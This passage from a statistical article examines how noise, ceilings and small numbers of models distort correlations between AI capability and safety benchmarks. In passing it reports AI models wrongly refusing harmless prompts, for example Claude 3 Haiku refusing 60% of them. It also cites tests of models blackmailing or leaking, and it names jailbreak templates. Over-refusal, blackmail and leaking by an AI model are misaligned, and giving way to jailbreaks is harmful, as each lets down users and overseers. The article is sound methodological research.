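Wang and colleagues report how much each model's score would typically change with a different sample of questions, and how widely scores vary across models. Dividing the first figure by the second and squaring the result gives the share of variance in scores that comes from question sampling.

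| Score | Standard deviation across models, in points | Median sampling error per model, in points | Approximate reliability | If the spread fell to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 8.7 | 1.6 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| GPQA | 18.2 | 3.3 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Misalignment safety | 26.0 | 4.0 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| R-Judge F1 | 14.9 | 1.8 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Jailbreak safety | 28.5 | 2.3 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

On the audit's full panel, question sampling is a minor problem. But the sampling errors leave out other noise, since the team ran each model only once per benchmark. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) reports that repeated runs with identical prompts can differ by 1 to 3 points, and that different evaluation software can shift a score by more than 5. MMLU scores in the panel have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so a 5-point shift for some of the models would obscure the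 real differences.

The reliability estimate for misalignment safety also depends on what counts as noise. Wang and colleagues split that test into its blackmail and leaking scenarios and found a correlation of 0.54 between models' scores on the two halves. A standard formula, 2h / (1 + h), converts a correlation h between halves into a reliability for the whole test, here 0.70. This is much lower than 0.98 because models can differ in how they handle blackmail and leaks, and the split-half method counts those differences as noise. The 0.98 estimate is appropriate for a researcher interested in these particular scenarios, while 0.70 is appropriate for one who treats them as samples of a broader tendency to misbehave, although it is based on only two samples.

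### When to correct for noise

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed recovering the true correlation between two measures by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) studies when this correction is legitimate. The paper uses the same formula but computes correlations across training examples instead of AI models.

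One study correlated two measures of how hard an image is for a neural network to learn, separately within each of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a standard image dataset. Each class had about 500 images, and each score was an average over two training runs. In 70 of the classes, Spearman's correction gave a correlation above 1 in absolute value, which is impossible for a true correlation. The largest was about 24,000. The correction divides by a number calculated from the estimated reliabilities, so it can give huge results when they are close to zero, as some were here.

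Li and Ni prove that, under fairly general conditions, estimating the reliabilities from separate training runs does not help, because the correction's mean squared error is still infinite. Capping impossible values at 1 makes the error finite, but in their base simulation it was still 0.52, compared with 0.12 for the uncorrected correlation.

Their own rule first tests whether each reliability is clearly above zero. If either fails, the researcher reports the uncorrected correlation and says so. If both pass, the researcher divides by the upper confidence limits of the reliabilities instead of the estimates, which makes the correction smaller. In simulations with true reliabilities of 0.2, the rule left the correlation uncorrected 87% of the time with 50 units and 12% of the time with 500. With 500 units it cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048, but with 50 units it performed about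 the same as no correction.

Panels of AI models are closer to the 50-unit case, though benchmark scores are usually far more reliable than 0.2. When both reliabilities are 0.95, the correction is safe and raises a correlation of 0.60 only to 0.63. In a panel of 20 models with a narrow range of scores, the correction would change the correlation more, but the reliabilities would also be harder to estimate, so it is often better to leave the correlation uncorrected.

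The correction also requires the errors in the two scores to be independent. In Li and Ni's data, two difficulty scores from the same training run had errors that correlated at 0.28. Their simulations suggest that an error correlation of 0.3 would push a corrected estimate up by about 0.15. Benchmark scores can also share errors, for example if a model loses points on both tests for badly formatted answers. Dividing by the reliabilities would then magnify a correlation that was partly due to those shared errors.

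The statistical test in Li and Ni's rule assumes equal noise for every unit, but scores near a benchmark's ceiling have less sampling error. On a 500-question test, the error is about 2.2 points for a model that scores 50% and 0.6 points for one that scores 98%. If every model scores 100%, the scores have no variance, so reliability is undefined and there is nothing to correct.

### Safety benchmarks with little spread

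Ren and colleagues found that MoralChoice, a test of moral decisions in written scenarios, was saturated, with most models scoring around 100%. Its capability correlation is 46.7% for chat models and 25.8% for base models. These figures are weak evidence that moral choice is independent of capability, because when most scores are nearly equal, a few answers determine much of the ranking. A harder version could easily show a much stronger relation, or a weaker one if a few poorly performing models produced the 46.7%.

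MACHIAVELLI is a less clear case. It measures harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text adventure games, and its three scores have correlations of −46% to −53% with chat models' capability. Ren and colleagues note that the scores hardly changed across models and classify the correlations as low. But if noise makes up a large share of such small differences, the true correlation is further from zero. With a reliability of 0.5, for instance, an observed correlation of −50% would correspond to a true one of about −71%. They report neither the spread nor the reliability of these scores, so readers cannot tell how much noise weakened the correlation.

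Wang and colleagues noticed a ceiling in their audit's jailbreak test and replaced the measure. The test originally used a single template, a role-play prompt known as AIM, and 11 of the 22 models refused every request under it. With that template, the adjusted correlation between jailbreak safety and AgentHarm safety was +0.50. When the researchers averaged the scores from three templates, no model remained at the ceiling and the correlation rose to +0.72.

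Their appendix gives the correlation for each template in the new test: +0.44 for AIM, +0.62 for a template that dictates the start of the answer, and +0.70 for one that forbids the usual refusal phrases. The last two each produced nearly as high a correlation alone as all three did together, which suggests that most of the gain came from avoiding the AIM ceiling and less from averaging out noise. With 19 models, the differences between these correlations could be partly due to chance.

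XSTest, another benchmark in the audit, has harmful prompts that a model should refuse and harmless ones that only look harmful. Every model refused between 83% and 100% of the harmful prompts, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. Across 17 models, AgentHarm safety scores had an adjusted correlation of only +0.24 with these refusal rates, though both tests concern compliance with harmful requests. This low correlation is poor evidence that AgentHarm measures something else, because the refusal rates varied so little and because AgentHarm agreed well with the jailbreak test, where scores varied widely.

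Wrongful refusal rates on the harmless prompts range from 0% to 60%, but only Claude 3 Haiku (60%) and o3-mini (30%) are above 15%. An ordinary correlation with these scores would depend mostly on those two models.

### Capability tests that still separate the strongest models

Saturation also affects the capability score. GPT-4o, released in 2024, already scored 100% on COPA, 95.8% on PIQA and 94.4% on ARC-Challenge, three of the twelve tests behind the Safetywashing study's capability score. Its scores on MMLU (84.4%) and MATH (82.9%) left more room for improvement. Its 68.7% on GSM8K is odd, because GSM8K's problems are school-level, while those in MATH come from competitions. The score may partly reflect how the software extracted GPT-4o's answers. If so, a more capable model might not close that part of the gap to 100%.

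By late 2026, GPQA Diamond was nearly saturated as well. OpenAI reported a score of 96% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The test has 198 questions, so Astra got about eight wrong, and the sampling error at that level is about 1.4 points. A perfect score would be only four points higher. If scores across a panel of leading models had a standard deviation of two points, their reliability would be about 0.5, though somewhat higher if the researcher cares only about these 198 questions.

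GPQA Diamond still separates strong models from much weaker ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks in May 2026 and looked for the five tests that best predicted the rest. The five were GPQA Diamond, HLE (a large set of very difficult academic questions), Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1 (abstract visual puzzles). Scores on these tests predicted a model's other scores with a median error of 3.93 points.

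That accuracy is good enough to place a model among 84, but far too low to rank the leaders on a nearly saturated test. The predictions put 92.1% of model pairs in the right order, but that figure ignores reversals when the true scores are within five points of each other. On GPQA Diamond, that margin would cover any possible gap between Astra and a better model.

ARC-AGI-1 is in a similar position. OpenAI's September 2026 table gives both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 98.5%, so the benchmark doesn't separate them. Of the five tests, HLE and Codeforces seem better suited to ranking the newest models, because HLE's creators aimed for harder questions than earlier exams had and Codeforces ratings have no fixed maximum. But their usefulness across 84 models doesn't prove that they separate the top five, so researchers should check the spread of scores in their own panel.

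A saturated test can also make a capability score less accurate. Standardising gives every test the same variance, so on a test where all models score between 98% and 100%, tiny differences count as much as real gaps on other tests. Suppose two tests measure the same ability, one with a reliability of 0.97 and a saturated one with a reliability of 0.5. The better test alone correlates with the true ability at 0.98, but the plain average of the two standardised scores correlates at 0.92.

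### Harder items and item response models

The most direct remedy for a ceiling is to add harder items. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks distinguish poorly between models near 0% and 100%, where a wide range of capability produces similar scores, so it combines benchmarks of different difficulty. On the S-shaped curve that its index uses, moving from 96% to 98% takes as much extra capability as moving from 50% to 67%. Rescaling the scores would restore the size of that gap but also enlarge the noise in it. A panel that includes weak models needs easy items too, or those models' scores will bunch together at the bottom.

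Harder items must test the same property as the easier ones, which is difficult to arrange for safety because a stronger jailbreak may require a different skill from the model, rather than more of the same one. Some items are also hard only because they are flawed. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that the automatic checks rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them. A model could fix every bug on such a benchmark and still score well below 100%.

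Averaging several templates, as the audit did, helps if they differ in difficulty, but an average can hide reversals. In Li and Ni's tests on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points with no examples in the prompt but lost by 16.6 points with two. On average, Qwen leads by 6.4 points, which doesn't describe the result in either setting. Li and Ni recommend averaging over settings not named in the reported result and keeping results for the named settings separate. "Jailbreak safety" does not name a template, so averaging over templates is appropriate, but the result for each template should also be reported.

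Item response models use the pattern of answers as well as the total score. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted them to eight safety benchmarks, with up to 192 language models. These models use the same kind of S-shaped curve as the Epoch Capabilities Index, but with a difficulty and a slope for each item instead of each benchmark. The slope, a, is the item's discrimination. If P is the chance that a given model passes the item, the information the item provides about that model is

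I = a²P(1 − P)

In a two-parameter logistic item response model, an item with discrimination a provides 0.25a² of information about an AI model's ability if the AI model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. At a 99% chance, the item provides about 0.01a², so it takes about 25 such items to match one at 50%. Item response models give more weight to items that discriminate well, so they can sometimes separate two AI models with the same total score. Researchers can also use them to choose items whose difficulty is near each AI model's ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recovered the full scores on several benchmarks fairly well with about ten items chosen this way.

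None of this can recover information lost to a ceiling. If every model passes an item, its estimated difficulty goes to minus infinity, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped all such items. Two models that pass every item in a test get the same ability estimate, however different they are. That estimate is finite only because the method assumes a bell-shaped distribution of abilities at the start, so the data provide only a lower limit on how safe these models are.

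Item response models also need more data than most capability studies have. To check stability, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and fitted each half separately. On AdvBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, the 25 items that discriminated best in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other without extra constraints. Adding assumptions about plausible values raised this to 68%. Each half still had several times as many models as the agent-safety audit's original panel.

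### Printing the spread beside the correlation

The easiest remedy is to report the standard deviation and range of both scores alongside every capability correlation, along with the number of models at the maximum or minimum. Adding the typical error in a model's score lets readers work out the reliability. The slope in original units is also useful, such as "two points on the safety test for every ten points on MMLU", because selecting models on capability changes the slope much less than it changes the correlation.

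Suppose two hypothetical benchmarks each have a correlation of 0.2 with capability. On the first, safety scores range from 20% to 95%, with a typical error of 3 points. On the second, they range from 96% to 100%, with a typical error of 1 point, and a third of the models get the maximum score. The first result is decent evidence of a weak relation among the models tested, though how strong the evidence is depends on the number of models. The second is compatible with either almost no relation or a fairly strong one, so the researcher needs a harder test.

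## Small numbers of models

The sample size of a capability correlation is the number of models, regardless of how many questions each one answers. Adding questions makes each model's score more precise, but it doesn't add models for estimating how capability and safety are related.

Merrill and colleagues had about 9,240 scored forecasts at their longest horizon, from 28 models that each answered about 330 questions. If every forecast counted as an independent observation, their correlation of −0.42 would have a 95% interval of roughly −0.44 to −0.40. When they resampled models instead, the interval ran from −0.72 to −0.02.

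Longer tests would not have helped the agent-safety audit much either. Wang and colleagues resampled the questions in each benchmark that had enough of them, and the resulting model rankings correlated with the originals at 0.97 or more on average.

### Intervals for a rank correlation

To get an approximate 95% interval, the researcher first applies the Fisher transform, which makes the sampling error roughly bell-shaped:

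z = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

The standard error of z for a Spearman correlation on n models is about

SE = √((1 + ρ²/2) / (n − 3))

The researcher then calculates the values 1.96 standard errors above and below z and converts both back to correlations. For ρ = 0.40 and 26 models, z is 0.42 and the standard error is 0.22, so the interval for z is 0.00 to 0.85, which corresponds to correlations from 0.00 to 0.69.

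| Correlation with | ρ | Models | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: ETHICS | 0.82 | 26 | 0.60 to 0.93 |
| Capability: MT-Bench | 0.79 | 26 | 0.53 to 0.91 |
| Capability: Chatbot Arena | 0.62 | 26 | 0.27 to 0.83 |
| Capability: MoralChoice | 0.47 | 26 | 0.08 to 0.73 |
| Capability: a benchmark exactly at the 40% cutoff | 0.40 | 26 | 0.00 to 0.69 |
| Capability: Discrim-Eval | 0.33 | 26 | −0.07 to 0.64 |
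| Capability: GCG jailbreaks | −0.28 | 26 | −0.61 to 0.12 |
| An early result in the agent-safety audit | −0.64 | 7 | −0.95 to 0.31 |

The intervals in the first seven rows are calculated as if all 26 chat models in the Safetywashing study had a score on each benchmark and were independent. If similarities between models from the same family reduce the effective number of models, the intervals are too narrow. The approximation also becomes rough below about ten models.

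With 26 models, an estimate has to be at least 0.71 for its whole interval to lie above the 40% cutoff that Ren and colleagues use, and about 0.01 or less for the interval to lie below it. ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench are therefore clearly above the cutoff, and the jailbreak tests and WMDP are clearly below it. Chatbot Arena, MoralChoice, Discrim-Eval and several others could be on either side.

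The finding that many safety benchmarks track capability holds despite the small sample, because several of the correlations are very high. The claim that around half do is less certain. All the correlations come from the same 26 models, so one unusual group of models can shift many of them in the same direction, and the errors won't cancel out across benchmarks.

Narrow intervals require far more models than most studies have. Estimating a correlation of 0.4 to within about 0.1 would take around 300 independent models.

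### Bootstrap intervals on small panels

A bootstrap over models avoids the formula's assumptions and can also account for error in the capability score's weights, which the formula leaves out. The weights come from the same panel as the correlation, so they too would change with a different sample. Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, collected scores for 51 models on 12 tests of spatial and robotic reasoning. They correlated the first principal component with general benchmark scores, which were available for some of the same models. To account for the error in the weights, they recalculated the component in every resample.

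| General benchmark | Models | ρ | Bootstrap interval | Interval from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar (reasoning about images) | 29 | 0.95 | 0.85 to 0.98 | 0.88 to 0.98 |
| GPQA Diamond | 23 | 0.73 | 0.38 to 0.92 | 0.41 to 0.89 |
| MMLU-Pro | 16 | 0.87 | 0.59 to 0.98 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Text chat leaderboard | 10 | 0.62 | −0.14 to 0.97 | −0.08 to 0.91 |

The two methods agree fairly well here, though the bootstrap intervals are a little wider each time. Navasardyan and Davtyan mark results on fewer than 15 models as underpowered. The warning is reasonable, but 15 is not a sharp threshold, and the values an interval excludes also depend on how strong the correlation is.

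The bootstrap becomes unreliable with very few models. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chat models act on needs that users imply but don't state. An AI judge scored the answers, so the team had two other AI judges rescore seven of the models and compared the rankings. For one pair of judges, the overall rankings correlated at 0.82, with a bootstrap interval from 0.32 to 1.00. The formula gives a wider interval, from 0.02 to 0.98.

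A bootstrap resample of seven models contains, on average, fewer than five distinct models, because some appear more than once. In many resamples, the two judges rank the remaining models in exactly the same order, so the interval reaches 1.00. Harfi and colleagues describe the overall rankings as highly stable, but their interval for another pair of judges runs from −0.14 to 0.96.

### Two correlations that disappeared

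When the agent-safety audit covered only seven models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety correlated at −0.64. Models that were better at recognising harmless records seemed worse at avoiding harmful tasks. One plausible explanation was that a model that classifies too many things as dangerous might both refuse harmful tasks and mislabel harmless records.

With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. Wang and colleagues checked whether the trade-off would return under other R-Judge scores, and it did not. The correlation was −0.05 using recall (the share of unsafe records the model catches), −0.09 using balanced accuracy and −0.29 using F1.

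With only seven models, two unrelated scores can easily appear correlated by chance. Their rank correlation will be at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative, about 27% of the time, and at least 0.64 in size about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from their 18 models and found correlations of at least 0.5 in size in a quarter of the draws.

Their table of scores is detailed enough to build examples. These two panels, chosen here to be extreme, come from the same 18 models:

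| Panel | Models | ρ between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety |
|---|---|---|
| First | Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-nano, Mistral-Nemo, DeepSeek-V3 | −0.75 |
| Second | Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini-2.5-Flash, o3-mini | +0.89 |

Neither list would look odd in a published paper. A researcher who happened to test the models on the first list would report a trade-off between the two safety skills, while one who tested those on the second would report a positive correlation.

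The estimate from 18 models is also uncertain. Its approximate interval runs from −0.45 to +0.48, and leaving out one developer at a time gives estimates from −0.22 to +0.39. The larger panel no longer provides evidence of a trade-off, but it doesn't show that the two scores are unrelated.

The other reversal was in the correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU, which fell from 0.85 on the audit's first nine models to 0.16 with 20 models. The first figure is slightly higher than the correlation between ETHICS and capability in the Safetywashing study. Anyone using that study's cutoff would have concluded from the nine models that specificity is largely a matter of capability, and from the 20 that the correlation is low.

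Chance is a less convincing explanation this time. A correlation of 0.85 across nine models is statistically significant (p < 0.01), and if the true value were 0.16, a random panel of nine would reach 0.85 only about once in a hundred times. The first nine may have been an unusual mix of models. Part of the drop may also have come from the team replacing developers' published MMLU scores with its own during the project. Chance is still possible, though, because the audit looked at many pairs of scores, and a few one-in-a-hundred results are likely among that many.

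A third estimate also shrank with more models. After adjustment for capability, the correlation between R-Judge specificity and misalignment safety was +0.41 on 18 models and +0.23 on 25. Wang and colleagues had decided to stop pursuing the result if the correlation fell below 0.30, so they ran R-Judge on no further models.

We would expect this pattern when researchers follow up their most striking results. A large correlation on a small panel is usually inflated partly by chance, and that inflation doesn't carry over to new models. Estimates that start near zero aren't inflated in this way. For example, the audit's correlation between capability and jailbreak safety started near zero and grew with the larger panel.

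Some results hold up better, such as the gap between capability's correlation with task success and its correlation with misalignment safety. Wang and colleagues repeatedly drew ten models at random from the 20 behind this result. The gap kept its direction in every draw and was at least 0.5 in size in 97% of them, so it doesn't depend on a few particular models. But every draw came from the same 20 models, so the check can't show whether the gap would hold in a new set.

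### What a small panel can detect

Statistical power is the chance that a study will find a significant result when a relation of a given size exists. Wang and colleagues estimated by simulation that their panel of about 18 to 21 models had only about 35% power to detect a correlation of 0.4. For 18 models, the smallest correlation they could detect with 80% power was 0.62.

The number of independent models needed for 80% power rises quickly as the correlation gets weaker. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 takes about 30 models, 0.4 about 50, 0.3 about 90 and 0.2 about 200.

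Low power makes a null result hard to interpret. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found no significant relation between any of the three widely tested safety benchmarks and task success, and the largest correlation was only 0.23 in absolute value. But the interval for AgentHarm, computed by resampling developers, runs from −0.79 to +0.23, so this panel can't rule out that models that do well on AgentHarm are much worse at ordinary tasks. Wang and colleagues say the null result doesn't establish that the benchmarks are independent of task success.

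When a study includes few models, the correlations that reach statistical significance tend to be too large. On 18 models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation is 0.4, every significant positive estimate will overstate it. A reader who sees only the significant results from several small studies will overestimate the correlation, even if each team did its calculations correctly.

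### Principal components from a handful of models

Chance correlations between tests are larger when there are few models, which inflates the share of variance captured by the first principal component. In the audit's analysis of five measures on 18 models, the first component captured 48.7% of the variance. It would capture 20% if the five measures were unrelated and the sample of models were unlimited, but it typically captured about 34% in the shuffled data.

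When the analysis used ranks, the share fell to 40.8% and no component passed the random-data test. The team had set a minimum share of 40% in its notes, and both versions of the analysis met it. A fixed minimum like this is of little use on a panel this small.

Having few models is much less of a problem for the twelve capability tests in the Safetywashing study. If twelve tests were unrelated, the first principal component across 26 models would typically explain about a fifth of the variance. Ren and colleagues found that it explained 70.8% for chat models.

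The number of models strictly limits the number of components. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compares 160 automated benchmark scores with 55 scores from human raters. More than 2,000 people rated over 13,000 conversations, but the study covers only four models, the Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters.

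Schaeffer and colleagues broke down the 160-by-55 table of correlations into independent patterns and found exactly three. They conclude that "most of the variance in correlations is captured by three underlying dimensions". With four models, no other data could have given more than three:

1. A correlation uses only each model's deviation from the mean on a test. With four models, each test has four deviations.
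2. The deviations add up to zero, so any three of them determine the fourth. Each test is therefore a point in a space of three dimensions.
3. The table of correlations is the product of a 160-by-3 table for the benchmarks and a 3-by-55 table for the human ratings. Such a product has at most three independent patterns.

With four models, replacing all the scores with random numbers would also have given three components. In general, n models allow at most n − 1 components, however many tests they take.

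The individual correlations are just as unreliable. For two unrelated, normally distributed scores on four models, an ordinary correlation is equally likely to take any value between −1 and +1. Half of these correlations are at least 0.5 in absolute value, and a tenth are at least 0.9. If none of the 8,800 pairs in this table were related, about 880 would still have correlations that large. With 160 benchmarks, chance alone would almost guarantee that every human rating correlated, positively or negatively, with at least some of them, a result Schaeffer and colleagues call promising.

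Some of the study's correlations are probably real, because the models differ mainly in size and larger ones do better on most tests. Schaeffer and colleagues caution that their predictions of human ratings may not generalise from so few models. This matters most for their safety results, where ratings for safety and for resisting adversarial prompts fell as most benchmark scores rose. That apparent negative correlation with capability is based on only four sizes of one model.

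The same limit affects Krakauer's analysis of changes over time. The earliest period has three models, so there can be only two components, and the first must capture at least half the variance. With four unrelated tests on three models, the first component would capture about 72% on average, compared with 79% in Krakauer's data. The latest period has four models, and unrelated tests would give around 60%, compared with the reported 64%. Krakauer's tests correlate positively on average, which is some evidence of a shared ability, but percentages this close to the chance level add almost no further evidence.

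### Many correlations at once

A study that correlates one capability score with 20 unrelated benchmarks has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant result at the 5% level, if the tests are independent. One common correction, the Holm–Bonferroni method, limits the chance of any false positives. It sorts the p-values and requires the smallest to be below 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next below 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. Another, the Benjamini–Hochberg method, is more lenient and limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass.

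ProactBench illustrates what these corrections can and can't support. Harfi and colleagues correlated its three scores and six standard benchmarks with one another, making 36 pairs on 16 models. The Recovery score measures whether a model offers something specific and useful after the user says the task is finished.

| Pairs | Number | Significant without correction | After Benjamini–Hochberg | After Holm–Bonferroni |
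|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 36 | 33 | 33 | 26 |
| Between two standard benchmarks | 15 | 15 | 15 | 13 |
| Recovery with a standard benchmark | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Harfi and colleagues take the last row as support for their claim that Recovery measures something the standard benchmarks miss. But a strict correction, which reduces the risk of claiming a relation that doesn't exist, makes it easier to conclude wrongly that two things are separate. Recovery's correlations with the six benchmarks average 0.51. With 16 models, a single correlation of that size has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.80, so it is compatible with almost no relation and with a strong one.

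A direct comparison supports the paper's claim better. The standard benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.83 on average, and the bootstrap interval for the gap between that figure and Recovery's average correlation with them runs from 0.08 to 0.57. Recovery seems less closely tied to the standard benchmarks than they are to each other, though the gap could be small.

Small numbers of models are also a problem for designers of safety benchmarks, who often want to show that a benchmark's correlation with capability is low. A non-significant result is not enough to show this, because the upper end of the confidence interval must also be low. A researcher who finds a correlation of exactly zero needs about 25 independent models to be confident that the true correlation is below 0.4, and one who finds 0.2 needs about 85.

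Corrections for multiple testing also assume that the researcher can list all the tests. Wang and colleagues compared three safety benchmarks with three outside measures, and only one of the nine adjusted correlations was significant, between AgentHarm and jailbreak safety. Its p-value of 0.0005 would remain significant after being multiplied by nine. They still don't claim that it passed a correction, because they chose later tests after seeing earlier results and might have run analyses beyond those nine.

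### Exact tests for very small families

The usual p-value for a rank correlation relies on an approximation that fails with few models. An exact permutation test avoids this approximation. The researcher keeps the capability ranks fixed and lists every possible order of the target scores. The p-value is the fraction of orders that give a correlation at least as strong as the observed one. With n models there are n! orders, so without ties the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/n!.

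| Models | Possible orders | Smallest possible p-value | Correlation needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 0.083 | impossible |
| 5 | 120 | 0.017 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.003 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 0.0004 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | below 0.000001 | 0.65 |

With four models, even a perfect ranking can't be significant at the 5% level. With five, only a perfect ranking can.

Merrill and colleagues applied this test to one developer's models at a time. For five Anthropic models, capability correlated with forecasting performance at −0.82. The exact p-value was 0.13, compared with 0.09 from the usual approximation. They say 0.13 is the lowest p-value possible with five models, but their own formula gives a minimum of 2/120, or 0.017. A correlation of −0.82 across five models isn't strong evidence. For ten OpenAI models, the correlation was −0.80 and the p-value was 0.008, which they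 estimated from 200,000 random orders instead of listing all 3.6 million.

The two correlations are almost the same size, so the p-values differ almost entirely because the numbers of models differ. The difference in p-values doesn't establish that the effect exists at OpenAI but not at Anthropic.

### When the panel is the whole population

Researchers who study the most capable current models can object that no larger sample exists, because only a few companies train them. A study that includes every such model is a census, which has no sampling error. On this view, a confidence interval that treats the models as a sample from a larger population is irrelevant to the study's question.

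The objection is sound for claims about only the models in the panel. Wang and colleagues treat their comparisons between benchmarks as descriptions of a fixed list of models. They show, for instance, that Llama-3.1-8B has the best AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models and the worst R-Judge specificity. Replacing one benchmark with the other would therefore change which of these models looks safest, and showing this doesn't require a larger sample.

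A census of models eliminates the error from sampling models only if it includes every model. If a researcher instead picks n of the N existing models at random, the standard error is the usual one multiplied by √((N − n) / (N − 1)). A panel of 18 out of 24 models would have about half the usual standard error. But models are usually missing because they can't run a test or aren't available to outsiders, so the formula will often overstate the panel's precision. Even a complete census leaves noise in each model's score, because it still uses a sample of questions and runs.

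Most uses of a capability correlation involve conclusions about models outside the panel. Ren and colleagues want to know which safety problems will shrink as developers build more capable models, which don't exist yet. A benchmark designer who reports a low correlation is usually making a claim about the benchmark that should also hold for next year's models. In both cases the current models are a sample, even if the researcher tested every one of them, so a small number of models still makes the estimate uncertain.

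Saying that capability "explains" benchmark scores also goes beyond describing the models tested. If six models have the same order on two tests, their rank correlation is exactly 1, with no need for a confidence interval, but the match could still be a coincidence. A permutation test can address this even when the data include every model of interest, because it compares the real pairing of scores with random pairings of the same scores and doesn't require treating the models as a sample from a larger population.

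The census argument is strongest where a correlation is least useful. For example, a company choosing between five available models has a complete list and doesn't need to generalise, but it doesn't need a correlation either, because it can read the five safety scores. It would need a correlation only to guess the safety of a model it hasn't tested, and for that purpose the five models are a sample.

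## What a correlation does and does not explain

Suppose a researcher has avoided every problem described so far, with sound capability tests and a large, varied panel, and finds a capability correlation of 0.62. Capability then accounts statistically for about 38% of the variance in the benchmark's rankings (0.62 squared), not 62%. This percentage does not show why the two rankings agree.

### From a correlation to a share of variance

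Ren and colleagues print correlations as percentages, which makes them easy to mistake for shares of variance, especially as the 70.8% in the same paper is a share of variance (among the capability tests). Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance in one score that the other predicts. Chatbot Arena's 62.1% becomes 0.621² = 0.39, or 39%. For a Spearman correlation, this is a share of the variance in ranks, which doesn't reflect the sizes of the gaps between scores.

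A correlation's practical meaning is easier to see in places on a ranking. In a panel of 26 models without ties, the ranks have a standard deviation of √((26² − 1)/12) = 7.5, so guessing the middle rank for every model gives a typical error of about 7.5 places. Predicting from the capability ranks instead multiplies that error by √(1 − ρ²). The last column below assumes both scores have bell-shaped distributions.

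| Target benchmark | ρ | ρ² | Typical error in predicted rank, out of 26 | Chance that the more capable of two models scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relation | 0 | 0 | 7.5 | 50% |
| Discrim-Eval | 0.33 | 0.11 | 7.1 | 61% |
| Exactly at the 40% cutoff | 0.40 | 0.16 | 6.9 | 64% |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.62 | 0.39 | 5.9 | 72% |
| ETHICS | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.3 | 81% |
| WMDP | −0.89 | 0.78 | 3.5 | 15% |

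Chatbot Arena counts as highly correlated with capability in the study, but knowing a model's capability rank only reduces the typical error in predicting its Chatbot Arena rank from 7.5 places to 5.9. Even for ETHICS, about a third of the variance in ranks comes from something other than capability.

A squared correlation is symmetrical. If capability ranks explain 39% of the variance in Chatbot Arena ranks, then Chatbot Arena ranks explain 39% of the variance in capability ranks. "Explain" here means only that one set of ranks helps predict the other.

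### Correlation and slope

A benchmark can correlate strongly with capability even if its scores barely rise as capability does. The slope of the straight line through the scores is

slope = r × (standard deviation of target scores / standard deviation of capability scores)

Two benchmarks can both have a correlation of 0.8 with capability and still have slopes that differ by a factor of ten. In a panel where capability scores have a standard deviation of 3, a benchmark whose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points has a slope of 4 points per unit of capability, while one with a standard deviation of 1.5 points has a slope of 0.4.

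Suppose a developer releases a model 2 capability points above the panel's average, and it scores 6 points above average on both benchmarks. Capability alone predicts 8 extra points on the first benchmark, so that result is no evidence of special safety work. On the second, capability predicts only 0.8 extra points. The remaining 5.2 points are almost six times the usual scatter around the line, which is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 points. Both benchmarks have the same correlation with capability, so the correlation alone would not have shown this difference.

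Ren and colleagues account for this by requiring a high slope as well as a high correlation before they call a benchmark prone to safetywashing. But they report few slopes. For TruthfulQA they give 38.2 for chat models and 30.8 for base models, without units. These can't be percentage points per point of the capability score in their appendix, because the chat models' capability scores there span more than 12 points, and their TruthfulQA scores would have to rise by over 400 percentage points across that range.

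In the discussion under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a commenter noted that the slope adds only the spread of the two scores to the correlation. The commenter suggested reporting either the correlation and the spread directly or the slope alone, since safetywashing depends on how much a score rises with capability. A co-author agreed that the spread was the more natural description, reasoning that if scores hardly differ across models of very different capability, a targeted safety technique will usually produce a much larger gain than capability does, so it would be hard to pass off one as the other. The co-author added that this isn't always true and that scores can have a small spread for reasons unrelated to a benchmark's quality.

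### How the scoring rule can settle the answer

The same answers from the same models can give a high or low correlation with capability, depending on how the researcher scores them. The clearest case is calibration, where chat models' accuracy correlated strongly with the Brier score but only weakly with calibration error. The Brier score is calibration error plus a term that reflects accuracy, and that term can dominate the score.

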